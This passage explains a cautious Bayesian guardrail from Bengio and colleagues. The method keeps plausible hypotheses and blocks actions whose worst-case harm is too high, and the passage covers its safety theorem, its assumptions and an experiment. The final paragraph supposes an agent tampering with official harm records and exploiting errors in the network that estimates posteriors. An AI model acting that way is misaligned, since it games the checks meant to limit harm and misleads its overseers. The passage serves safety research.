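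The cautious method ranks hypotheses from most to least probable. It keeps a hypothesis if its posterior is at least α times the sum of that posterior and the posteriors of all hypotheses ranked above it. Its risk estimate is the highest risk under any hypothesis it keeps. At α = 0.01, it keeps all three hypotheses and blocks the low rate. At α = 0.05, it drops the depletion hypothesis and approves the low rate at an estimated risk of 4%.

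By the theorem, if α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest predicted risk is never below the true risk. The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior doesn't increase on average as data arrive. This posterior therefore has at most a probability δ of ever falling below δ times its prior. As long as it stays above that level, it also exceeds α, and the method keeps the true hypothesis. A single δ covers all decisions, whereas the action filter's error probabilities add up over time. The limit on harm still applies to each action separately, so the permitted risks add up across actions.

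The theorem requires a finite or countable list of hypotheses. Most importantly, the list must include the true hypothesis and give it a positive prior. A list that leaves out depletion gives no protection against it, and neither does a single world model that leaves it out. To choose α, the designer also needs a lower limit on the true hypothesis's prior. If that prior is 20% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.01. With a million equally likely hypotheses, α must be below 0.00000005, and the method may then keep so many alarming hypotheses that it blocks nearly everything.

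Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from an unchanging source. After enough data, the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm predicts a risk at least as high as the true one. In the example, that hypothesis is depletion, with a product of 0.018. The result doesn't establish how much data is enough, and the observations of an agent whose policy changes as it learns don't meet its assumptions.

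An experiment tested both methods in a game with ten possible actions and 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about their rewards. A reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that killed the agent. With a small α, the agent rarely died, but it rejected almost every action and earned little. With a large α, it died often. At δ = 5%, the theorem would require α to be below about 0.00005, which is so small that the agent would do very little. The true hypothesis was always among the 1,024, so the experiment did not test what happens when it is missing.

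Data may also fail to distinguish real harm from recorded harm. "Harm occurs" and "officials record harm" predict the same data as long as the records are accurate. If officials stop recording some kind of harm, the data favour the hypothesis about records. With a small enough α, the method probably keeps both hypotheses until the first such failure. An agent could therefore avoid tampering with the records if tampering is harmful under the hypothesis about real harm. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to compute the posteriors efficiently and how to correct for errors in a neural network that estimates them, including errors that the agent has learned to exploit.
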